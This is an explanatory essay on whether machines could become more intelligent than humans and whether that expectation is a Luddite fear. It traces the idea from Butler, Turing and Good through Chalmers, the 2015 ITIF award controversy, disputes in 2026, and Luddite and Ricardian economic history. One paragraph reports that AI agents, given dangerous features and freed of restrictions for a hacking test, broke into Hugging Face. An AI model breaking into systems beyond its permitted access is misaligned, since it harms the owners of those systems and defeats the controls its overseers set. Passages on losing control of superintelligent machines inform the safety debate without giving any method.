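# Could machines become more intelligent than humans? The expectation and the charge that it is a Luddite fear

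## The expectation, the critique and the questions put to each case

Superhuman machine intelligence, or superintelligence, is a hypothetical machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds at almost all intellectual tasks. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) regard it as a real possibility, and several companies have made it their stated goal. Some critics see this expectation as an old fear of machinery, the same fear that led English textile workers to break machines two centuries ago. Others argue that such a machine is impossible or very unlikely, or that anyone who built one could not truthfully claim to have done so. Critics often make these arguments together, although they address different questions.

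### What the words mean

A pocket calculator does sums better than anyone alive, and a chess program beats every grandmaster. Both are examples of narrow superiority, meaning that a machine is better than any human at one bounded task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise classes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman in single domains and therefore not superintelligent.

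Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. *From AGI to ASI* puts it at roughly the level of the median human, and adds that the first such system would already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) defines it as a machine that can carry out any cognitive task a human can, which is a much higher standard, since no single human can do them all. The paper also criticizes writers for using AGI and superintelligence interchangeably.

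Some researchers would drop the term AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether humans are general and call AGI a flawed concept. They propose instead an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do. So a researcher can reject the idea of AGI and still aim to build superhuman machines. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about present methods, co-wrote the paper.

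### From Butler to Bostrom

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler compared the rapid improvement of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants, and concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be "the inferior race". He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

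In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He also answered a list of objections, including one he named after Ada Lovelace, that a machine originates nothing and does only what its makers order. In a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

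In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that a rapid series of improvements, an "intelligence explosion", would follow. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from the 1990s, defined the later term "superintelligence" as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the term to a wide public, Bostrom asked how anyone could keep control of such an intellect.

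### The argument for expecting it

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In condensed form, his argument that machines will become more intelligent than people is as follows.

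1. The human brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey natural laws, and human intelligence arises from it.
2. People will be able to build a machine that does as much, by copying the brain or by some other route.
3. The method that produces this machine, or another that it soon leads to, will be one that its makers can improve.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be machines more intelligent than any human.

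A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers defined the term this narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence. His time limits are looser. Human-level machines should come within centuries, and each later step within decades of the one before.

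Chalmers gave two reasons for thinking that people can build such a machine. First, physical processes can be simulated to any degree of accuracy, so a simulation can in principle reproduce what the brain does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it faster. Opponents have raised several kinds of objection to this claim, including a mathematical argument from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. Chalmers set aside one family of objections by stipulating that intelligence be measured entirely by behaviour. Whether a machine understands the superintelligent answers it produces is then a separate question, and those answers will change the world whether or not it does.

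The claim about improvement is less obvious than it looks, because some methods of creating intelligence cannot be extended to create more of it. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process so that it produces geniuses. Past a certain point, making a brain simulation more faithful does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, can be extended, because its users can revise the learning algorithm or train for longer. Anyone who still rejects the claim has to hold that human intelligence is at or near a limit, either of what can exist or of what people can make. Chalmers found little reason to believe this, and thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach such a limit.

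His route from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion, and it rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines can build a successor better by a constant factor *δ*, the gain after *n* generations is *δ*ⁿ. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold increase takes about 48 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. Diminishing returns don't always impose a limit, though. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, pointed to the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms keep shrinking while its sum grows without limit. The outcome depends on how fast the returns fall, and neither Chalmers nor Yampolskiy had a measurement of that.

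The expectation does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If people kept improving a human-level machine at an ordinary pace, it would still surpass humans, only later. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whom Yampolskiy was answering, gave six arguments against runaway self-improvement but did not argue that AI would fail to reach superhuman intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have questioned what "intelligence" means for machines, but the argument does not strictly need the word. Chalmers restated it with two capacities. Systems with more of the first, *G*, can build systems with still more of it. His example is programming ability. The second, *H*, is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and a large enough rise in *G* always brings some rise in *H*. If people can create systems with more *G* than they have themselves, both capacities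 will rise. He conceded that how far such capacities go together is an open question, and that the capacity to do science is more likely to rise with *G* than the capacity to be happy.

One weakness of the argument as a forecast is that its horizon of centuries and its exception for defeaters make it very hard to disprove. Good was bolder. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978, and according to Chalmers he later said 2000. Chalmers gave somewhat better than even odds to human-level AI before 2100 and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He took the field's long run of failed predictions as a reason for caution. Those failures count against anyone who names a year, but they don't weaken the argument's premises about brains and methods.

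### The charge that it is a Luddite fear

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and about 1817, and their name later became a term of abuse for opponents of technology. The Luddite-fear critique extends it to people who expect or dread machines more intelligent than themselves. Reconstructed as premises, the critique is this:

1. People have feared again and again that machines would displace them.
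2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. The fear of machines more intelligent than people is a fear of the same kind.
4. Therefore it is probably wrong too, and deserves no more belief than the others did.

The reasoning relies on a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. This is a legitimate method, and insurers use it routinely. Butler's letter even gives the critic a good example, because Butler extrapolated from a large steamship and the pocket watch much as later writers have extrapolated from computers. If the inference was poor in 1863, a critic may fairly ask what has improved it. But Butler gave no date nearer than "the course of ages", so nobody can count his forecast as a failure.

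Some of the old fears may have proved wrong and others not, which is a question for the historical record. A machine is a substitute when it does a worker's task instead of them, and a complement when it makes their remaining work more valuable. A word processor is a substitute for the copy typist and a complement for the novelist. The comforting reading of industrial history depends on machines having complemented workers enough, which required that workers still had work to do. If a machine did almost every intellectual task better than anyone, there might not be enough work left for it to complement. The critique therefore depends mostly on the premise that the new fear is "of the same kind" as the old ones, and a critic cannot simply assume it.

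In 1950, Turing expressed distrust of a related kind of induction. He observed that people who have seen thousands of machines, each with a very limited purpose, conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing was criticizing an inference from past machines to what machines can never do, whereas the Luddite-fear critique starts from past fears. Both inferences share a weakness, because even many past cases provide little evidence about a new case that differs from all of them in the respect that matters.

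If fear can produce belief in superior machines, as the critique holds, it can also produce disbelief. Turing described a "Heads in the Sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful, and suspected that it was strongest among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking most. Some of those who expected superior machines were also not afraid of them. Good's article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

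### Possibility, claim and fear

Anyone who claims that superhuman machines are impossible or unlikely has to say which of Chalmers's premises they reject. Good considered a version of this claim in 1962. He suggested that machines might reach a ceiling, where they were enormously useful for retrieving information but wrote music and poetry that seemed uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, and how the Luddites behaved has no bearing on whether he was right.

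The statement that the makers could never truthfully claim to have built such a machine adds nothing if the machine is impossible, because every such claim would then be false. It makes a separate point only if it is about evidence, meaning that the makers could not show they had succeeded even if they had. There is reason to worry about this, because a company that both builds the machine and defines the term can easily make the two match. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites the legal dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI as a sign that AGI is a contested label with high stakes, and describes how Microsoft has framed its goal as a "Humanist Superintelligence", a term Microsoft defines itself.

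Turing recognised the difficulty in 1951. He wrote that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any given range of tests, but that this would prove little, and that the machine would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake and never learning from correction. A machine that learned would impress him more, but its builder might arrange its lessons so that it developed as he had planned, which Turing thought almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Solely to test the builder's good faith, he proposed that the machine be taught by a schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings. The builder could maintain the machine and return it to an earlier state, but could take no part in the lessons.

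Whether machines can surpass humans, whether a claim that one has done so can be tested, and whether the fear of them is well founded are therefore separate questions. If machines can never match the best human minds, there might still be a sound test, which every machine fails, and workers who feared for their trades might still have been right. If a laboratory builds a superhuman machine that many people had expected on good grounds, outsiders might be unable to verify it because the judges cannot follow its work and disagree on what counts as superhuman. The critique of the fear can also be right that people believe in the coming machine merely because new machinery alarms them, as it alarmed others before, even if the machine is possible and its powers are easy to demonstrate. Turing's position in 1951 was close to this last case. He thought intellectuals were probably mistaken to fear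 for their jobs, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines, but he expected the machines to overtake them anyway.

A past case becomes evidence for or against any of this only when one can answer five questions about it:

- What did people fear or predict? A weaver's fear for his wages and a prediction that no machine will ever play good chess are different things, and neither is a forecast of superintelligence.
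- What happened, and by when? An undated prediction cannot fail, and a dated one can fail merely by being early.
- Did the machine take over the whole capacity or part of it? Narrow superiority, however complete, is compatible with human superiority everywhere else.
- What did people have left to do, and did the machine make that remainder more valuable or less?
- Who could check the claim? Anyone who knows the rules can read off the result of a chess game. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score systems and sometimes people, asks for more trust, because the score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which decides what it sees, remembers and may do. A formal proof asks for less. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step, though a person must still confirm that the statement in Lean is the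 theorem everyone had in mind.

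## The Luddite Award of 2015 and the charge of Luddism against warnings about AI

In the mid-2010s the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave a yearly Luddite Award for the worst obstruction of new technology. On 21 December 2015 it announced ten nominees and invited the public to vote online (ITIF, 2015). One nomination went to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and ITIF named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as examples. Another went to the campaign for a ban on "killer robots". Most of the other nominations had little to do with AI, such as those of Wyoming for outlawing citizen science and Ohio for banning red-light cameras.

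ITIF announced in January 2016 that the alarmists had won with 27 per cent of the vote. An even split would have given each nominee 10 per cent, so the win was clear. But anyone could vote, so the figure shows little more than which entry the people who found the poll disliked most. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported that neither man had been nominated directly, although ITIF's own list names both.

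Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, did not think that either man was a Luddite. "No, of course not," he said, and called them pioneers of science and technology. But he argued that by "demonizing AI in the popular imagination" they had encouraged people who really were hostile to technology, and that frightened policymakers would spend less on research. He also found it ironic that hardly anyone had invested as much in AI as Musk, including in research to make it safe. According to *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a February 2016 post in ACM Ubiquity, the award's main winner for 2014 was the group of state governments that had stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling its cars directly to buyers.

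In the report on the nominees, which Gizmodo quoted, Atkinson granted that people could debate whether AI systems would ever become fully autonomous. But he said they should not debate that this was a long way off, "more like a century than a decade". He thought it was too early to worry about Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and that more warnings could end all funding for AI except money for controlling it. His forecast about funding is independent of his forecast about machines, because warnings could reduce research budgets and still be correct.

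### Atkinson's case of 2016

Six months later, Atkinson (2016) set out a fuller argument in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths*. He listed five fears that he considered myths: that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, spread bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. He wrote that AI systems "are no different than shovels or tractors".

Atkinson drew his argument about jobs from economic history. Predictions of mass unemployment are old, he wrote, and "they are as wrong today as they have been in years past". He argued that machines cannot easily eliminate jobs because nearly all AI is narrow and does one thing well. Even a more capable AI would leave plenty of work, because a firm that needs fewer workers has lower costs, and the savings reach the public as lower prices or higher wages. People spend that money on other things, which other workers are paid to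 produce. Atkinson argued that this is why unemployment has historically been lower when productivity was higher.

He and John Wu later examined 165 years of United States census data on occupations in *False Alarmism*, which Futurism's *No Need To Panic* describes. The data are strong evidence against the claim that machinery in general destroys employment. But the machines of that period each left people other work to do, and the argument about spending depends on that. If a machine could also produce what the savings buy, much less of the money would reach workers as wages.

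Atkinson's answer to the fear of superintelligence has a different structure, and only part of it draws on the past:

1. The warnings overestimate the pace of progress. Silicon chips are improving more slowly than before, and AI outside deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) has made only modest advances.
2. Machines and human minds are completely different systems. Even major advances in computing are very unlikely to produce a machine with humanity's intellectual capacity, imagination or adaptability.
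3. If people did build human-level machines, the machines would remain under human control, because nobody would build them unless they were largely safe and worth the cost. All technologies on the market have to meet this condition.
4. Governments should therefore assume that AI will be fundamentally good, and address its risks if and when they arise.

The exception in the first step turned out to be the important part, because the chatbots and AI agents of 2026 are products of deep learning. In the second step, Atkinson rejected Chalmers's premise that people can build a machine that does what the brain does, but a difference in construction is not enough to refute that premise. A pocket calculator is also a completely different system from a mind, yet it can do arithmetic. Atkinson supported this step with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that people "generalize from performance to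 competence". When they see a machine do one thing well, they assume it can do everything else that a person with that skill could do. Brooks's warning is a good reason to distrust announcements of superintelligence, but it does not show any limit on what later machines can do.

The third and fourth steps are hard to reconcile. Builders can make sure that a machine is safe before they build it only if somebody studies its risks in advance, but Atkinson's policy postpones that study until the risks appear. He did ask governments to fund research on safer and more transparent AI, which is close to what the people he called alarmists wanted.

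An incident in 2026 suggests that companies don't always wait until a system is safe. That summer, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blamed reckless experiments. By his account, OpenAI wanted to do well on a hacking test, so it took a fairly ordinary kind of agent, gave it dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many copies into a poorly contained environment. Newport doesn't believe that superintelligence is coming, but his account counts against Atkinson's third step, because a company in a race ran a system that was not largely safe.

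### The replies

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark replied to ITIF in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), three days after it announced the nominees. They wrote that thousands of AI researchers had signed the open letters behind the nominations. Turing and Norbert Wiener, a founder of control theory, had also warned about superhuman machines, and Russell and Tegmark concluded that if these two, Bill Gates and Musk were all Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". Russell added Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to the list in slides from January 2017 that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published. He made the same reply in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

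The list of names shows that people who like and understand technology can also expect such machines. It doesn't show that they are right, since a great engineer can be a poor forecaster. It also doesn't address ITIF's definition of a Luddite. According to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015), ITIF counted anyone "who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", so an inventor can be a Luddite about one invention. Russell and Tegmark gave a better answer when they said they did not want to hold AI back. They wanted research on keeping it beneficial so that work on AI could continue, and they thought this research should start early because the hardest questions might take decades.

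In his slides, Russell asked whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment. Someone who asks for containment normally expects the reactor to work. Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on a chapter of the book, describes human-level or superhuman machines as the long-term goal of AI research. On this view, the people who warn about AI are taking the field's goal seriously, and it was Atkinson who doubted that the field would achieve it.

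Others thought the warnings were ordinary. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) treats them as the usual advice about a powerful technology, and mentions a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists met to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Andrew Maynard wrote in Fortune (2023) that Musk and Gates rejected only the view that every technological advance is good for society in the end. The post in ACM Ubiquity made a similar point by asking whether the supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and of the Montreal Protocol, which removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use, were "all mere Luddites".

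### An attack on motives and an inference from the record

Someone who calls a warning Luddite may be explaining why the person who gave it believes it, or comparing it with earlier warnings that proved false. Explaining the belief this way attacks the person's motives and has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

Both sides attack motives. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists names that critics have given to warnings about AI, including "luddite", "technophobic", "paranoid" and "techno-panic". It attributes the sceptics' views to ignorance of the literature, cognitive bias and conflicts of interest, and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark about the man whose salary depends on his not understanding something. The ACM Ubiquity post calls ITIF's labels ad hominem and dishonest, but also suggests that ITIF may have wanted to please the technology companies, which the post claims provide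 most of ITIF's money.

Motives matter when readers have to take somebody's word. They can check Atkinson's argument about spending and jobs without knowing who funds ITIF. But he gave no calculation for his estimate of "more like a century than a decade", so readers have only his judgement to go on and may reasonably ask what he stood to gain. The same applies to people who work in AI and put a number on the chance of disaster.

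The comparison with earlier warnings is a real argument, and it can be expressed in numbers. Suppose a critic counts five earlier machines, say the power loom, the steam engine, the tractor, the automatic telephone exchange and the office computer, none of which left most people without work worth paying for. What is the chance that the next machine will?

A standard answer is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has happened in *s* cases out of *n*, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next case as

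(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that the cases are alike, that each has the same unknown chance *p* of displacement, and that before the first case every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Five cases without displacement have probability (1 − *p*)⁵, so low values of *p* get more weight than high ones. The weighted average of *p*, which is the chance of displacement in the next case, is then (1/42) ÷ (1/6), or 1/7. This is about 14 per cent, down from one half before the first case. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next five machines displaces people generally is 5 in 11, or about 45 per cent.

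Everything depends on what the critic counts:

| Cases counted as alike | Cases | General displacements | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five machines above | 5 | 0 | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| Fifty important inventions | 50 | 0 | 1 in 52 (2%) |
| Five machines, one of which did displace people generally | 5 | 1 | 2 in 7 (29%) |
| Machines better than people at almost all intellectual tasks | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 (50%) |

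The one half in the last row is just the starting assumption, with no cases to change it, so it is no reason for alarm. Statisticians also use other starting assumptions, and a common one named after Harold Jeffreys turns the 1 in 7 into 1 in 12. The rule doesn't determine which row to use. That depends on whether the new machine is of the same kind as the old ones, and Atkinson simply asserts that it is when he compares it with shovels and tractors.

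Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, think that predicting AI's future from the past "stands on shaky ground". If they are right, the objection applies to both sides, because someone who rejects the tractor as a guide to AI cannot then cite another past technology as proof of danger.

The calculation also gives no probability that anyone will build a superhuman machine, because it only concerns what happens once a machine exists. It works poorly for extinction too. Anyone who looks back over the record will find that no machine has wiped out humanity, however dangerous the machines were, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look.

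### Who gains from the fear

Yampolskiy borrows a distinction between intellectual and politicized scepticism from a 2018 paper by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Intellectual sceptics want to understand the matter better, while politicized sceptics want some other result. The standard example of politicized scepticism is the tobacco industry, which for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe. Baum worried that AI companies might spread doubt about superintelligence in the same way to avoid regulation, and that academics might do so to protect their field's reputation and funding. He found hints of this in 2018 but nothing on the scale of tobacco. Yampolskiy also quotes Baum on a less calculating motive. Some people may reject the news that a machine outperforms them, even if it is true, because it threatens their sense of their own worth. This is close to the objection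 Turing called "Heads in the Sand".

Newer critics reverse the accusation, as they think companies profit from belief in superintelligence, including fear of it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power". It argues that when Sam Altman of OpenAI or Musk warns of catastrophe while building the technology he warns about, he presents himself as humanity's reluctant guardian, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, O'Sullivan argues, attention moves away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. An essay in Prospect in autumn 2026 makes a similar case and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained that the news treats industry insiders as the experts, whether they promise wonders or doom, and either ignores the industry's critics or puts them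 in a "sceptics box".

Atkinson would agree with these critics that superintelligence is not close, that the idea owes a lot to science fiction, and that talk about it distracts policymakers. They disagree about almost everything else. Atkinson wanted governments to speed up AI, while the critics want governments to control it. His list of myths includes job losses, bias and lost privacy, which O'Sullivan and the Prospect essay count among the real harms. Some critics of the industry have adopted the insult "Luddite" for themselves. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss AI as the latest round in a long power struggle in which employers use machines to weaken workers. Luddites of this kind can fear for their jobs without expecting superintelligence.

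Atkinson also expected warnings to drive investment away, whereas O'Sullivan thinks that they help to attract it. Russell and Tegmark noted in 2015 that AI had received more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate grew heated, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found. This counted against Atkinson's prediction even when he made it, but it does not prove O'Sullivan right, because investors had other reasons to like AI. One of O'Sullivan's own examples, the American executive order of 2023, also fits his view poorly. He says that it imposed its most forceful obligations on developers of the largest models, which is an odd result for companies that wanted minimal regulation.

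The critics also disagree about whether the companies mean what they say. O'Sullivan calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". After talking to people connected to the companies, Newport has come to think that the belief is sincere. He thinks this makes it worse, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on a race care less about the damage done along the way. The Prospect essay suggests that the industry has promoted its myth so successfully that it now believes it.

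### The dispute of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He posted that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". According to the Prospect essay that reports all this, few journalists asked where such claims came from, and most assumed that the people building AI must know best.

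The complaint is partly fair. People who build a system know in detail what it does now, but building it has not been shown to make them good at forecasting the next ten years, and Hubinger's estimate is a judgement that outsiders cannot check. The suspicion that the warnings serve the companies fits some speakers less well than others, including Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon, who was accusing his former employers.

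It better fits Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams, he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of a machine a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He was responding, at least implicitly, to a mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. Wang asked the industry to leave its "default path" and to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of what Wang wrote but noted that he had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed that companies stop training new frontier models at once and that a deal be negotiated with China.

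In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a pause and a ban. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark could answer ITIF by saying that they didn't want to slow research down, but Sanders, Ansari and Fithian openly want to hold a new technology back, so they are Luddites by ITIF's definition. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to the alarm that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the people to fear were the "technofascists" who control the software. She and Fithian disagree about what machines will be able to do, and neither could settle that disagreement by calling the other a Luddite.

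## The Luddites and the later fears of machine unemployment

Calling the expectation of smarter-than-human machines a Luddite fear assumes that earlier fears of machinery proved wrong. The Luddites feared for their wages and trades, and none of their demands concerned machines that might outthink people. Their case can show whether workers were wrong to expect machinery to ruin them, but it includes no failed forecast about machine intelligence.

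### The machine-breakers

The attacks began in March 1811 near Nottingham, among framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-powered frames. The knitters made their living from the frame, which was by then more than two hundred years old, so they objected to how some employers used it rather than to machinery itself. Some hosiers made broad fabric on wide frames, then cut it up and sewed it into cheap stockings that soon fell apart. The knitters also complained of lower piece rates, payment in goods instead of money, and the hiring of "colts", workers who had not served an apprenticeship. Bands of men who signed their letters with the name of a mythical Ned Ludd broke about a thousand frames in the first year. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the old rates.

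In Yorkshire the machine-breakers were croppers, well-paid men who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Two machines, the gig mill and the shearing frame, did the same work with far less labour. A Tudor statute forbade gig mills, and the croppers had asked Parliament to enforce it, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. In 1812 they began to break the machines. That April they attacked Rawfolds Mill, where the defenders killed two of them, and later that month a group of croppers shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire, where food was scarce and expensive that spring, crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

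Fear of replacement explains less of the Luddites' machine-breaking than the modern meaning of "Luddite" suggests. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) conclude that the Nottingham knitters cared more about wages and working practices than about mechanization, and that the Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the Yorkshire croppers clearly set out to slow mechanization.

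The government sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, although Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. The knitters had also sought a law to regulate their trade. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the Lords rejected it, and in 1814 Parliament repealed the old national rules on apprenticeship. Scattered attacks continued until about 1817.

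### What happened to the textile workers

The croppers were right about their prospects. According to figures cited by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817. By then 1,170 of 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

Much better figures survive for the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home and made up a far larger trade. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) collected these figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. The earnings are in old pence (240 to the pound).

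| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers in cotton | 184,000 | 240,000 | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| A handloom weaver's weekly earnings | 240d | 99d | 75d |
| Power looms in Britain | very few | 14,150 | at least 100,000 |

Prices changed too, but not by enough to make up the loss. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food in the years around 1800 and 103 pounds in the years around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Factory workers in cotton, the most innovative industry in the country, did not gain what the weavers lost. Their weekly wage rose from 121d in 1806 to 124d in 1820, but fell by about 10 per cent after inflation.

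The power loom cannot explain all of this. Piece rates for weaving began to fall around 1800, when almost all cotton weaving was still done by hand. The trade was easy to learn and needed little money to enter, so it had filled with newcomers during the good years. But the loom removed any chance of recovery. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Weavers who wanted to leave had few factory jobs open to them, since power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820 and preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Many weavers also hated the idea of the factory, with its bell and its fixed hours.

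Spinning had gone differently. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn then created a boom in weaving, which gave work to many former spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that this good outcome misled economists about what would follow. Spinners outside the cotton districts fared worse. Most hand-spinners were women and children, and many spun wool in counties far from Lancashire. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have found that hand-spinners earned very little even before the machines arrived, so the loss fell on families with little to spare.

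The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. By Allen's estimate, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages caught up during the rest of the century. The size of the gap depends on which wages and prices one uses. In the several series that Acemoglu and Johnson compare for 1770 to 1833, the rise in real wages ranges from 8 to 40 per cent. But the rival series all show that wages across the economy hardly rose until well into the 1810s and rose steadily from the late 1830s.

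Mokyr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Luddites' fear did not come true. They find no evidence that machinery caused mass unemployment, and note that the weavers' children could become mill workers, engineers or telegraph operators. They also concede that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Whether the fear was justified therefore depends on whose it was and over what period. Machines did not make British workers permanently poorer, but a thirty-year-old weaver who feared for his own living in 1806 was right.

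### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, in which he said he had changed his mind, and that replacing human labour with machines was "often very injurious" to the labouring class.

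Ricardo's example in the chapter is a capitalist who pays £13,000 a year in wages. His workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, and he consumes the £2,000 of profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his £2,000, only £5,500 is left for next year's wages, and the workers whom the other £7,500 used to pay lose their jobs. The machine can be a good investment for its owner even though the country now produces fewer goods in total.

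The argument assumes that employers pay wages out of a fixed fund, an assumption later economists rejected. According to Mokyr and colleagues, Ricardo thought the case was rather special and expected higher productivity to lead to more saving, and so more demand for labour, in the long run. They still describe him as "terribly wrong" about the overall demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think Ricardo had good reason to worry. In 1819 he joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief, which heard a great deal about workers who could not live on their wages, and weavers were protesting at the same time. This evidence is circumstantial, and they acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind.

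In a private letter of June 1821, Ricardo also considered the extreme case, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour. The recovery of wages later in the century does not count against this statement, because no machinery of that century came close to doing all that work.

### The "Luddite fallacy" and what it depends on

Economists have since used the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving machines must leave a growing number of people without work. They argue that people who believe this wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to be done. Their usual reply, like Atkinson's, is that lower costs lead to lower prices, higher wages or higher profits, people spend the money, and firms hire workers to meet the new demand. The new jobs may be in the same trade or another, and some are of a kind that did not exist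 before.

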